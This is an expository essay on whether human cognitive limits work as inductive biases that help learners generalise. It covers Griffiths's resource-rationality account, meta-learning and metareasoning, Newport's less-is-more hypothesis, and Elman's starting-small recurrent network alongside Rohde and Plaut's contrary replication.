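# Human cognitive limitations as inductive biases: do limited learners generalise better?

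## Inductive bias, generalisation and the ways a learner can be limited

An inductive bias is anything other than the data that makes a learner prefer one conclusion to another. The term comes from machine learning, but psychologists also use it for people. Human learners are limited to one lifetime of experience and one brain, and they can pass on knowledge only through slow channels such as speech. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, Griffiths (2020) argues that these limits explain much of what is distinctive about human minds, including their inductive biases. Some psychologists and linguists had earlier made the stronger claim that limited learners generalise better because of their limits. Large language models are an awkward comparison for that claim, because they learn language very well even though their developers have relaxed nearly all of these limits.

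### Why data alone never settle the matter

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, illustrate inductive bias with a puzzle. A learner is told that the string "1,2 -> 3" is valid and must guess which other strings are. One learner guesses "3,4 -> 5", reading the digits as consecutive numbers. Another guesses "3,4 -> 3", assuming that valid strings share characters with the example. "3,4 -> 7" is equally defensible, since 1 and 2 add up to 3. The example fits all three guesses, so a learner's preference for one of them must depend on something other than the example.

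More examples would rule out some guesses, but never enough to settle what happens to unseen inputs. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, show this by counting. Suppose a function turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Each of the 16 unseen inputs could go to any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions (about 288 quintillion) fit the observations. For each of the 19 possible outputs, exactly 19¹⁵ of these functions send 0 there, so the observations alone give no reason to prefer one. Most people would still say 0 goes to 0, because "every number goes to itself" seems the obvious rule. But the rule x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), wrapped round at 19, fits the same three observations and sends 0 to 9.

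Ebtekar and colleagues argue that calling the first rule simpler doesn't justify preferring it, because simplicity depends on the language used to write the rules, and any preference can be redescribed as a preference for simplicity. Experience can't supply the first bias either. They imagine a population of creatures, each hard-wired to compute one function, in which a creature survives a day only if it maps that day's number correctly. After three days, every survivor handles 4, 8 and 11 correctly. If the starting population contained all functions in equal numbers, one in 19 of these creatures survives the fourth day, no better than chance. Evolution can strengthen a bias only if some functions are already more common than others in the starting population, as they would be in nature, where simple mechanisms form more easily than elaborate ones.

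Every learner that generalises has an inductive bias, and the open questions are which bias it has and where that bias came from. Biases can come from quite different sources. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, whose list of useful biases includes knowledge of the subject, a preference for simplicity and analogy with earlier learning. Bias and data can also substitute for each other. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) describes a trade-off in which a learner with less data needs more bias to reach a good answer, and Goyal and Bengio (2020), in *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition*, call biases "training data in disguise". They also warn that an imperfect bias does most harm when data are plentiful, and that even a good bias may then give less of an advantage.

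### What counts as generalising

A learner generalises when it does well on cases it did not learn from. Researchers usually test this on held-out examples from the same source as the training data, which measures only generalisation to similar cases. Out-of-distribution generalisation means doing well on cases that differ systematically from the training cases, and it is harder to reason about. Goyal and Bengio point out that standard learning theory assumes training and test cases come from the same distribution (the same mix of cases in the same proportions). Without that assumption, the theory gives no guarantees unless someone adds a new assumption about how the old and new cases relate. They contrast a rule such as "national income grows by five per cent a year", which may describe one country for a while, with E = mc², which holds wherever one tries it. Both rules could score perfectly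 on a test drawn from the training years.

Robustness to corrupted input is also distinct. The task and the right answer stay the same, but noise, blur or bad weather degrades the signal. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), a set of tests for image-analysis models, measures this with 15 synthetic corruptions, each at five levels of severity. The terms are not always used consistently. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) defines robustness to distribution shift separately from robustness to noisy or distorted input, yet counts poor image quality as distribution shift.

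Success at one kind of generalisation does not guarantee success at another. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey, distinguishes robustness, transfer to a new domain and the ability to combine familiar parts in new ways. For systems that learn by trial and error, *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that strong performance under one kind of shift does not establish robustness under others. A finding that some limit "helps generalisation" therefore means little unless we know which kind the experimenters measured.

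### How a transformer language model works

Much of the evidence on limits comes from experiments on language models, nearly all of which are now transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced. A transformer is a neural network, which consists of many simple units joined by weighted connections. The weights are its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. During training the network processes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The loss measures how poor each prediction was. It is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that followed. With base-2 logarithms, a probability of one half gives a loss of 1 bit and a probability of one eighth gives 3 bits. Training averages the loss over a great deal of text and adjusts every parameter slightly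 in the direction that lowers the average. To generate text, the network picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and repeats.

Attention sets the transformer apart. For each token, the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. This lets "it" late in a paragraph draw directly on a noun near the beginning. The context window is the text available for these lookups. Recurrent networks, the older design, had to compress everything read so far into a single summary, whereas the transformers tested in *Characterizing Verbatim Short-Term Memory in Neural Language Models* (2022) could retrieve earlier words exactly and in order. Plain attention does not weaken words with distance.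 Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), in *You don't need long context*, list current models with windows from 200,000 tokens to just over a million. *War and Peace* in English is about 753,000 tokens long.

Perfect recall is expensive, though. Belcak and colleagues found that generating text with three large models cost between 3.6 and 7 times as much per token with a 256,000-token window as with a 16,000-token one. Designers have responded by giving models less exact access to distant text. Google's Gemma 4 mixes layers that attend to the whole window with layers that attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on its own models, describes attention that merges older tokens into compressed entries and keeps only recent ones exact, partly because recent tokens usually matter more. Lossless lookup thus holds for the plain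 transformer, but some of the newest models have a mild recency bias, a built-in preference for nearby context.

### Five limits

A limited learner has a binding cap on some resource, meaning that the learner would behave differently without the cap. A cap set by the learner's biology or its designer is an imposed limit, as opposed to a preference learned from data.

The limit on data is the easiest to see. Griffiths, Lake and colleagues estimate that a person learns language from 10 million to 100 million words. In *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, Thamma and Heilbron (2025) write that children reach the lower figure in roughly their first two to five years and the higher by age 12. DeepSeek trained its larger V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, roughly 250,000 times the higher human figure. Researchers impose a similar limit on some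 networks by training them on a child-sized body of text, and Griffiths and colleagues note that language models are much less impressive when trained this way.

Computation is the processing a learner can use, whether for learning or for a single decision. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) reports a survey by the neuroscientists Zheng and Meister, who found that people process just about 10 bits a second when typing, moving, perceiving or remembering. The figure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of the task, so it includes which key a typist presses but not how hard they press it. The closest equivalent in a language model is the thinking budget, the amount of reasoning text it may write before it must answer.

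Working memory is the small store that holds recent information while it is in use. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* recounts how estimates of working memory's size fell from about seven items to about four chunks (meaningful groups such as 007). In the experiments in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, people who could not silently rehearse recalled about three. Speech arrives at five or six syllables a second. *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning* explains that listeners must therefore recode each stretch into something more compact before the next one overwrites it. A neural network's equivalent is its context window, which designers can limit by shortening it or making older words fade.

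A network's model capacity is how much lasting information its parameters can hold about the training data. DeepSeek's two V4 models allow a rough comparison, since they trained on nearly the same amount of text but one has 1.6 trillion parameters and the other 284 billion. The smaller model does worse on tests of knowledge but roughly matches the larger on reasoning when given a bigger thinking budget, which suggests that extra computation can make up for having fewer parameters on some tasks but not others. *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019) gives the closest figure for people, estimating that an English-speaking adult has learned about 12.5 million bits about the language, most of it word meanings. This is an estimate of what people have stored, and the most they could store may be far higher.

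The last limit is communication. People cannot copy what is in one brain directly into another, so they rely on talk, teaching and writing. A trained network's parameters can be saved as a file, and anyone who has the file can run a second copy with everything the original learned. Machines can still face this limit, and Griffiths gives the example of a space probe with a slow link to Earth.

People have several cognitive limits at once, whereas an experimenter can impose just one on a network. Thamma and Heilbron, for example, made a comparison that would be impossible with children. They gave small transformers a fading memory and compared each with a model that lacked it but had the same starting weights and saw the same text in the same order.

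A limit on a learner usually produces a bias, but the two are different. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) distinguishes hard restrictions, which remove some solutions from a learner's reach, from soft biases, which leave every solution available but favour some. For example, to fit a curve to a few points, one can allow only straight lines, or allow very wiggly curves but penalise them more the wigglier they are. Both methods draw a line through points that lie along one, but only the penalised method can adapt to points that follow a complicated curve. A limit may therefore help a learner only through the preference it creates, in which case a designer could build in the preference without the limit.

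### Three claims to keep apart

Discussions of human limits and learning tend to run together three claims that can be true or false independently.

Griffiths argues that people have their biases because their minds developed to cope with limited time, computation and communication. Evidence for this explanation has to come from human behaviour, particularly from whether people's habits look like good uses of scarce resources. The explanation does not imply that the limits are an advantage, because people could use limited resources well and still do better with more.

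According to the less-is-more hypothesis, limited memory and processing help learners, especially children learning a language, to generalise better than they would without those limits. Testing this requires comparing the same learner with and without the limits, or at least learners who differ in little else. Comparing children with adults falls well short of this, since they differ in much more than memory.

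The engineering claim is that imposing such limits on neural networks would improve them. This could be false even if less-is-more holds for children, because a network trained on trillions of words may learn from the data whatever the limits would have supplied. It could also be true for reasons unrelated to people. Thamma and Heilbron's fading memory, once they kept the last few words intact, improved their networks' language learning but made them worse at predicting how long human readers spend on each word. Gains on broad tests may also not extend to the cases that interest linguists most. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026), building human-inspired biases into transformers trained on child-sized amounts of data improved their general command of grammar, but did not help them generalise the rules for which a child's input seems to offer too little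 evidence.

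## Griffiths's argument: limits define the problems human minds solve

Griffiths starts from a method that David Marr, Roger Shepard and John Anderson, three theorists of the mind, each arrived at. To explain an ability, they asked what problem it solves and what the ideal solution would be, then used that ideal to make sense of what people do. Researchers had applied the method to single abilities, such as categorising things or working out causes. Griffiths asks what all the problems human minds face have in common, and answers that people must solve them with limited time, computation and communication. These limits also make one another worse. Having less time means people can do less computing, and being unable to share thoughts directly makes it hard for them to draw on other people's brains.

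Earlier writers had listed ways in which people differ from AI systems, such as learning from few examples. Griffiths wants to explain why people have these traits. The explanation works only as a contrast with machines, because all vertebrates live under the same limits. The limits alone can't explain why people write books and gazelles don't. Griffiths accepts this and suggests reviving the old definition of humans as animals that think, now with the emphasis on "animals".

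### Learning from one lifetime of data

Limited time constrains human learning in several ways. People must learn some things quickly, because someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would be killed before seeing them all. They must also choose between exploring to gain information and exploiting what they already know. Information is more useful to someone who will have many chances to use it, so people should explore most when young and exploit more later, which may partly explain why humans have a childhood. Even a lifetime of learning provides less than a million hours of experience.

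Machines can learn from far more data than a person meets in a lifetime. Griffiths calculates that reading aloud the 400 billion tokens used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would take more than 5,000 years at 150 words a minute. By the same arithmetic, the 33 trillion tokens used to train DeepSeek's larger V4 model would take about 420,000 years. Engineers who want a better system can often get more data, and Griffiths notes that this has usually worked better than designing good biases, a pattern known as the "bitter lesson". People can choose carefully what to attend to, but they have only one lifetime in which to learn, so to do well they have to start with biases that point towards the right answers.

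Griffiths describes such biases using Bayesian inference. A learner gives each hypothesis a prior probability before seeing any data. It then multiplies each prior by how probable the data would be if that hypothesis were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a learner is choosing between two hypotheses about a language, and each sentence it hears is twice as probable under the true one. If it starts with even odds, ten sentences bring it to odds of about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the truth. If it starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 against the truth, the same ten sentences only bring it to about even, so the better prior is worth ten sentences of data. Psychologists can also infer which prior would explain the conclusions people draw from limited data.

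This leaves open where a good prior comes from. One answer is meta-learning, which means training across many tasks so that the learner acquires a good inductive bias for new ones. Griffiths uses a popular algorithm called Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), which searches for good starting weights for a neural network. It minimises

L(θ) = Σₜ Lₜ(φₜ), where φₜ = θ − α∇Lₜ(θ).

Here θ stands for the starting weights and Lₜ for the loss on task t. The gradient ∇Lₜ(θ) gives the direction that raises this loss fastest, so subtracting it lowers the loss, and α sets the size of the step. The inner loop is ordinary learning: the network starts from θ, takes one step on task t and ends up with weights φₜ. The outer loop adds up the losses that remain on all the tasks after those steps and adjusts θ to reduce the total. MAML is therefore designed to find starting weights that perform well after a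 little learning, even if they perform poorly on every task before it.

A network with a single weight can show this. Suppose the ideal weight is 2 for one task and 6 for another, the loss is the squared distance from the ideal, and α is 0.25. Starting from 0, one step takes the weight to 1 on the first task and 3 on the second, leaving losses of 1 and 9. Starting from 4, one step takes it to 3 on the first task and 5 on the second, leaving a loss of 1 on each. The outer loop would settle on 4, which solves neither task but is close to the ideal weight for both.

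On the Mindscape podcast in February 2026, Griffiths used languages to explain the two loops. The inner loop learns English, Korean or Urdu, each from a child's five years of input, and the outer loop looks for the starting weights that make all of these easier to learn. In the 2020 paper, Griffiths compares the inner loop to learning within a life and the outer loop to evolution, which tunes creatures to the environments they are likely to meet. The comparison depends on learners having limited data, because with unlimited data there would be little point in tuning their starting state. The analogy with Bayesian priors is exact for at least one popular kind of meta-learning.

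MAML's starting point is a soft bias in Wilson's sense, and Griffiths described it that way in February 2026 in *The Laws of Thought*, an episode of the SuperDataScience podcast. Older machine learning methods limited what a system could represent, whereas meta-learning only sets where in the space of solutions the system starts.

In this account a short life makes a strong bias necessary, but the bias itself comes from the outer loop, which needs many tasks and a great deal of total data. The shortage of data also doesn't determine which bias people end up with. Griffiths hopes meta-learning can help here too, by showing which starting biases are enough to reach human-level solutions from human amounts of data.

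Griffiths now describes the problem as a gap of 4,995 years, the difference between a child's five years of speech and the 5,000 that a language model might need. On Mindscape the upper estimate for the model was 50,000 years, which is still well short of the amount of text used to train DeepSeek's newest models. The comparison is also rough because a large language model learns many languages, programming and a good deal of law and medicine from its text, so only part of that text goes towards matching a five-year-old's English. Griffiths also attributes part of the gap to children's other experience of the world and to their using language to get things done. Some of that is data of another kind, so innate bias has to explain less than the full 4,995 years.

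### Solving problems with one brain

The Rubik's cube shows how limited computation changes a solution. Mathematicians have proved that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer. The shortest solutions have little structure that a person could learn, so they have to be stored in a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves. They memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred short sequences and work through intermediate goals, such as completing one side. Their solutions are longer than necessary, but the whole method fits in a booklet.

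Griffiths concludes that breaking a problem into subgoals is a response to limited computation. Early AI researchers, inspired by human problem-solving, treated it as a central part of intelligence. A system with enough computation could skip it and plan all the way to the end. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they could not see their purpose. Such a move may serve no particular goal beyond slightly improving the chance of winning many moves later.

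Real machines also have limited computation, so the contrast with human minds is one of degree. In an earlier talk, *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) pointed out that AI systems then played badly at video games that require an abstract goal, such as fetching a key to open a door two screens away. Those machines had far more computing power than a person, but still too little to see that far ahead without subgoals. Griffiths also compared the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who could evaluate perhaps three moves a second, with IBM's Deep Blue, which could evaluate at least 100,000. The physicist Neil Gershenfeld objected that the figure for Kasparov was misleading, because each of those three steps updates a huge number of features of the position at once, so the brain may be doing much more computing than the count suggests. Human computation would still be limited, but it would be harder to measure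 how far people are "doing more with less".

The formal tool here is rational metareasoning, which means reasoning about how best to reason. Classical decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the highest expected utility, the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. It ignores the effort of working this out. In metareasoning the agent first chooses a computation c, and the best choice is the one with the highest value of

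maxₐ Σₓ p(x | a, c) u(x) − cost(c).

Here u(x) is the utility of outcome x, and p(x | a, c) is the probability that the agent gives to x if it takes action a after running computation c. The first part is how good the best action looks after thinking, and the second is how much utility the thinking uses up. Suppose a person is choosing between a familiar restaurant worth 10 and a new one that is equally likely to be worth 0 or 16. Without further thought, the new one is worth 8 on average, so the person should choose the familiar one. If careful thought would reveal the new one's value, the person would go there half the time and get 16, and otherwise get 10 at the familiar one. That averages 13, so the thinking is worthwhile if it uses up less than 3. The agent's probabilities have to be well calibrated, because otherwise a computation that made every option look wonderful would score best.

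Choosing what to compute also takes computation, which could lead to an endless regress. In the 2019 talk, Griffiths treats this choice as a series of small decisions about what to compute next, a type of problem that existing methods for learning by trial and error can handle.

In the talk, Griffiths also explains how making good use of limited computation can produce a bias. Suppose someone judges a gamble by imagining a few possible outcomes. If they imagine each one as often as it really happens, a rare disaster will usually not come up. In Russian roulette with six chambers, they would have to imagine 38 outcomes to be 99.9 per cent sure of picturing the bullet at least once. (Griffiths says about 51, which is the number for 99.99 per cent.) A person who can imagine only a few outcomes does better to sample each in proportion to its probability multiplied by the size of its utility,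 good or bad. This overstates the chance of extreme events, but the estimates vary much less from one small sample to the next. It would explain why people worry too much about sharks and plane crashes, as psychologists have long observed. Griffiths calls this approach resource rationality. The 2020 paper applies the same idea to the puzzle of why psychologists think people irrational while computer scientists find them impressive. Limited computation forces people to use shortcuts that sometimes fail, but it also gives them reason to use what they have very well.

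### Pooling what separate brains know

If minds could copy their contents, shortages of time and computation would matter much less. Griffiths remarks that being eaten by a tiger might not be so bad for a system that had already passed its data to another copy of itself. People have to work around these limits in other ways. Teaching lets a learner spend limited time on well-chosen examples, and writing preserves knowledge after a person dies. Division of labour allows specialists to learn from more data within one field, and companies and scientific journals organise the results. Language is the closest people can get to copying information from one brain to another. Griffiths also cites researchers who attribute the way languages build sentences from reusable parts to the short time available for passing languages on.

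Since the obstacle is a poor connection between many small processors, Griffiths looks to computer science for algorithms designed for that situation. One of these, the particle filter, splits a Bayesian calculation into parts. Bayesian beliefs can be updated one observation at a time, with

p(h | d₁, …, dₙ) ∝ p(dₙ | h) p(h | d₁, …, dₙ₋₁),

so the probability of hypothesis h after n observations is proportional to its probability before the latest one, multiplied by how well h predicts that one. (This assumes that, once h is known, the observations are independent of each other.) A particle filter doesn't store these probabilities. It keeps a collection of hypotheses in which the more probable ones appear more often. When a new observation arrives, it weights each hypothesis by how well it explains the observation and draws a new collection, favouring those with high weights.

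To turn this into a model of culture, Griffiths gives each person one hypothesis and treats drawing the new collection as the next generation's choice of whom to learn from. In a population of 100, half might believe A and half B when an event occurs that is four times as probable if A is true as if B is. If young people choose teachers in proportion to how well the teachers' beliefs explain the event, about 80 of the next 100 will believe A. An ideal Bayesian who began undecided would also give A a probability of 80 per cent, though nobody in the population has calculated it.

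The model shows how a society could work out more than any of its members can, but it relies on people choosing teachers for the accuracy of their ideas. If they follow the rich or the famous instead, the proportion of people holding each hypothesis no longer tracks the evidence. The model also has a known weakness of particle filters. Once nobody holds a hypothesis, copying can't bring it back, even if later evidence would favour it. Finally, the model covers only how societies find out what is true. Griffiths notes that they also have to find better ways of doing things, as when each generation improves a technology, and that this is an optimisation problem that calls for other algorithms.

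### What Griffiths does not claim

Griffiths argues that people face only a small subset of the problems that machines might face. A system built without human limits may therefore lack subgoals, language or teaching, which in his view would make it a different kind of intelligence, not a lesser one. Machines need human-like traits when they face human-like limits. A system for studying cosmology has little data and can't get more, and software that adapts to a new user must learn quickly or the user will give up on it. Driving and medical care require decisions under time pressure. Machines that face every human limit at once are rare, because engineers can usually remove a limit by giving a machine outside control, a mains supply or a single task.

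Griffiths does not think that limits explain every human failing. After the 2019 talk, the political scientist Robert Axelrod asked about people who eat too much sugar though they know it is bad for them, and Griffiths replied that not all poor choices come from limited computation. The 2020 paper includes a similar condition, that the limits give insight into human minds only to the extent that those minds are adapted to them.

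Griffiths has been less clear about whether the limits are good for people. When the psychologist Alison Gopnik asked after the talk whether limited computation might help people discover the structure of the world, Griffiths answered that it is "a feature", because it forces people to become good at managing their own thinking. But he also described apparent defects in human thought as real consequences of the limits. In both the talk and the 2020 paper, he argues that limits force people to develop such skills, but he doesn't compare how well a limited and an unlimited learner generalise on the same task.

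### Restatements in 2026

Griffiths's account of the three limits has changed little since 2020. On a 2026 research page, he still attributes what is distinctive about human intelligence to them and names the 2020 paper as the summary of the lab's approach. In a *Guardian* essay of 3 May 2026, *Will human minds still be special in an age of AI?*, he objects to treating intelligence as a single scale, like height, on which machines will overtake people. He argues that short lives, limited data and having a body have pushed people towards finding patterns efficiently and cooperating.

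*The Laws of Thought*, published that year, has a different framework. According to a review in American Scientist (2026), it follows three mathematical approaches to the mind: rules and symbols, neural networks, and probability theory. In *From Descartes to Deep Learning*, Griffiths picks out five ideas from the book, the last of which is the gap between children and chatbots. Griffiths also wrote a technical book on resource rationality, *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, with Falk Lieder and Frederick Callaway.

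The 2020 paper treats inductive bias mainly as a way to learn from less data. On the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired (*BI 233 Tom Griffiths*, 11 March 2026), Griffiths added an emphasis on generalisation, saying that bias also affects which solution a learner finds, and so what it does in unfamiliar cases. Large neural networks have weak biases, so two systems that do equally well on familiar problems may behave differently on unfamiliar ones. Griffiths expects such differences to appear only out of distribution. A developer with enough training data might cover nearly every case that users care about, and then the differences would hardly matter in practice.

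Griffiths's favourite example of strange machine behaviour is weaker evidence for the argument about limits than it may seem. Language models of GPT-4's generation were better at counting the letters in a string when the answer was 30 than when it was 29, because "30" appears more often on the internet. On SuperDataScience, Griffiths said that newer models still show the effect, though less strongly, and often write code to check their answer. The error comes from training a system to predict text, so a machine with very little data and computation could make it too if it were trained the same way.

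Griffiths has also become more relaxed about large-scale training. In the 2019 talk, Griffiths warned that adding data and computation would not necessarily produce the generality of human intelligence. By 2026 Griffiths was telling both podcasts that designing good biases is a hard scientific problem, while scaling is engineering that works. Asked on SuperDataScience how human limits should guide AI design, Griffiths replied that they don't necessarily have to. Developers could keep building systems that diverge from people, or give them more human-like biases so that their solutions make more sense to us. On Mindscape, Griffiths added that systems with human-like biases might learn from less data and use less energy, but would also be less likely to find solutions that people would miss. On Brain Inspired, Griffiths preferred AI that is not like us, because it could help people discover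 things they wouldn't find on their own.

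## The stronger claim that limited learners learn better

Griffiths is ambivalent about whether human limits are good for people, but in 1990 the psychologist Elissa Newport argued that they can help children learn language. People who start a language in childhood usually end up with a better command of it than people who start later, and Newport proposed that this is partly because children have smaller working memories than adults. Three years after she proposed this "less-is-more" hypothesis, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman seemed to find the same effect in a neural network.

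### Why a small memory might help a child

Newport's case drew on learners' mistakes. Elman (1993) recounts in *Learning and development in neural networks* that late learners and native learners at a comparable stage may make about as many errors, but of different kinds. Late learners tend to treat a complicated word as a frozen whole and use it where some part of it doesn't belong. Young native learners more often leave parts out. In English, the late learner's mistake would be like "she will walked" and the child's like "she walk yesterday". The child has left out the ending, but already has "walk" as a separate piece.

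Newport gave two reasons why children might be better at finding the pieces. First, they may pay more attention to the parts of a word that stand out to the ear, which often coincide with the meaningful parts. Second, they may take in less of a word and its meaning, which leaves fewer possible links between the two. "Unlocked" has three parts, and its meaning has three elements (locking, reversal and the past). An adult who takes in all of it could link any of seven combinations of parts, counting single parts, with any of seven combinations of elements. Only three of those 49 possible links are needed. A child who catches just one part and one element has a single link to consider, with a one in three chance of being right. With four parts and four elements, the adult has 225 possible links to consider, while the child still has one, with a one in four chance of being right.

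In 1993 Goldowsky and Newport tested this reasoning in a simulation, with a filter that let a learning model take in only part of its input. *Beyond Static and Linear* (Bu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter made the model better at learning rules for forming words.

The filter only removes information, so a learner with the full record could in principle ignore the same parts, or do better still by comparing words. For example, "un-" also appears with the meaning of reversal in "untie" and "unpack", but it appears with past meaning only when "-ed" is there too. A filter therefore helps only a learner that uses its data imperfectly. Children may well be such learners, but then the benefit depends on how they learn, and a better method might make the limit useless or harmful.

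The psychologist Yaakov Kareev offered a statistical reason why small memories might help. People judge whether two things go together from the few cases they can hold in mind, and small samples tend to make correlations look stronger than they are. If two quantities follow bell curves and have a true correlation of 0.5, half of all samples of seven cases will show a correlation above about 0.53, whereas the median for samples of 100 is almost exactly 0.5. (The average over samples of seven is slightly below 0.5, because the samples that miss on the low side miss by more.) *The cognitive roots of regularization in language* (Ferdinand, Kirby and Smith, 2017) describes an experiment that Kareev and colleagues published in 1997, in which people who could repeat fewer digits from memory overestimated the more common outcome and people with larger memories did not.

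Exaggeration makes a real relationship easier to notice, but small samples also show relationships that don't exist. If two normally distributed quantities are unrelated, about one in four samples of seven observations will still show a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. So a small memory is an advantage here only if missing a real pattern does more harm than believing in a false one.

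Ralph Hertwig and Peter Todd made the general case in 2003 that cognitive limits can make people's thinking more robust and help it carry over to new situations. Their argument is part of research on fast and frugal heuristics, simple decision rules that ignore most of the available information. For language, the most influential evidence came from Elman.

### Elman's network that had to start small

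Elman was puzzled that humans had evolved such a long childhood, which is dangerous for children and demanding for their parents. Griffiths later suggested that a long childhood gives people time to explore. Elman suspected that immaturity itself makes learning more effective, and he tested this with a simple recurrent network, a design he had introduced a few years earlier.

The network reads a sentence one word at a time and tries to predict the next word. Between its input and output is a layer of 70 hidden units, whose activity depends on the word it has just read. After each word, the network copies that activity to a set of context units, which feed back into the hidden layer along with the next word. *The Simple Recurrent Network*, a chapter in a handbook on such models, points out that this is an ordinary layered network except that part of its input is its own previous state. That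 state is its only memory of the sentence so far. Like a transformer, the network learns by adjusting its weights to improve its predictions.

Elman built a small artificial language with ten nouns, twelve verbs and the word "who". Verbs had to agree with their subjects, so "boys chase" was correct and "boys chases" wasn't. Some verbs needed an object, some could take one and some couldn't. Relative clauses could sit inside other relative clauses, as in "dogs see boys who cats who mary feeds chase". To predict "chase" rather than "chases", the network had to remember that "cats" was plural while it processed "mary feeds". It also had to predict that no object would follow "chase", because the object, "boys", had already appeared. Elman gave each word an arbitrary code, with "boy" no more similar to "boys" than to "feeds", so the network had to learn for itself which words were nouns and which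 were plural.

When Elman trained the network on the full language from the start, it failed, even on the training sentences. It might match "boys" with the right form of "see" across a relative clause, then wrongly predict "chase" right after "girl".

Elman then staged the input over five phases of 10,000 sentences each. Every sentence in the first phase was simple, with no relative clause. Over the next four phases, the share of complex sentences rose to 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. The network went through each set five times, and this time it learned the language. Nobody can predict the next word exactly, so Elman compared the network's probabilities with how often each word followed in that context. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the final network scored 0.852. It also did well on new sentences, some of which Elman designed to test particular structures.

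Elman thought that children don't get their language in stages like this, because they hear complicated sentences from the beginning, but that children themselves change. In a second simulation, the network got the full language throughout but began with a short memory. During the first phase, Elman wiped the context units after every third or fourth word by setting them all to a neutral value of 0.5. The interval between wipes then grew to four or five words, five or six, and six or seven, and in the last phase there was no wiping. The first phase took twelve passes through the data, compared with five in the staged version, but the network ended up just as good as the staged one.

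Elman explained both successes in the same way. Four things affect which words can come next in this language: whether a word is a noun or a verb, whether it is singular or plural, what kind of object a verb takes, and how deeply a clause is nested. In the full language they interact across long stretches of text, and the network finds a rough solution that works often enough to be hard to improve on. With a short window, the network receives little besides simple sentences and fragments of complex ones, where nesting plays no part. It learns the other three distinctions cleanly and builds on them when its memory grows. Activity in the hidden units supported this explanation. In the successful network, different patterns marked number, verb type and depth of nesting, whereas the patterns in the failed network were noisy and overlapped.

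Early learning has such lasting effects because of how these networks change their weights. The adjustment to a connection is

Δw = η × f′ × error × a,

where η sets the size of the steps, a is the activity of the unit sending the signal and f′ is how sensitive the receiving unit is to small changes in its input. For the kind of unit Elman used, f′ equals the unit's own activity multiplied by one minus that activity. A unit at 0.5, typical at the start of training, has a sensitivity of 0.25. A unit that training has pushed to 0.99 has a sensitivity of about 0.01, so the same error changes its connections 25 times less. The network also keeps no record of past examples that it could go back to, and can move to a new solution only in small steps. It is most flexible when it has seen least, and may get stuck with a conclusion it reached too early.

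The same explanation implies that starting small can make learning worse. Elman gave the example of a network learning "either A or B, but not both". If training holds back the case where both are true, the network learns "A or B", which fits everything it has seen, and often can't unlearn it when the missing case arrives. Elman also thought that noisy early data could help by keeping a network from settling on a rule until it has seen more. So a limit helps when the learner can use the data that gets through to learn distinctions it needs for the rest, but does harm when that data supports a different rule.

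### A replication with the opposite result

Elman's result depended on the network failing when it was trained on the full language from the start. In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) trained the same kind of network, with the same number of units, on a very similar grammar, and it learned without staged training.

They made the language more like English by adding constraints of meaning. Dogs could bark but not sing, and the verb "walk" could take an object only when a person was walking a dog. They made six versions of the language, varying how far these constraints linked a noun to the clause describing it. One version had no constraints of meaning and was close to Elman's original. For each version, they trained 20 networks on a corpus in which 75 per cent of the sentences were complex, and 20 on a staged course that worked up to the same corpus,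 for a total of 240 networks. Every network made 26 passes through its data.

Staging did not improve results with any of the six, and across all of them the networks that started with the full language did significantly better. Their advantage was larger when the relative clauses fully respected the constraints of meaning than when they ignored them. Starting small was especially harmful in the version closest to Elman's. The networks that started with the full language also learned to predict well. Rohde and Plaut knew the exact probability of every next word, so they could measure the error in each network's predictions. For these networks, the error fell from 2.6 to 0.024 in the version closest to Elman's, and to 0.092 in the version with the tightest constraints of meaning. They were nearly perfect on sentences with one relative clause and good with two. They did much worse with three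 or four, though people also struggle with such sentences.

The training settings seem to account for much of the difference. Elman started from weights within 0.001 of zero, while Rohde and Plaut drew theirs from between −1 and 1. Rohde and Plaut also used a much smaller learning rate and momentum, which carries part of each adjustment over into the next. They made the network's outputs probabilities that add up to one, and used an error measure suited to that. When they went back to settings like Elman's, the networks did badly with or without staging, and starting small gave no advantage. The squared error was 0.088 with the full language and 0.107 with staging, against 0.0042 with the better settings. Because Rohde and Plaut changed all the settings together, this run can't show which one mattered most. Elman had also reported the same failure after varying the learning rate, the starting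 weights and the architecture, so poor settings may not fully explain it.

Rohde and Plaut did find one case where staging helped. They removed every connection between a noun and the clause describing it, including agreement, and made every sentence complex. Staging then cut the error from 0.105 to 0.064. In such a language, a network must carry information across words that give no hint of it. Real languages are seldom like this, because the words in between usually give some hint. Rohde and Plaut explain that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first and extend them step by step, so they start small even without staging. Simplified input can even set them back, because they form habits that they must later undo.

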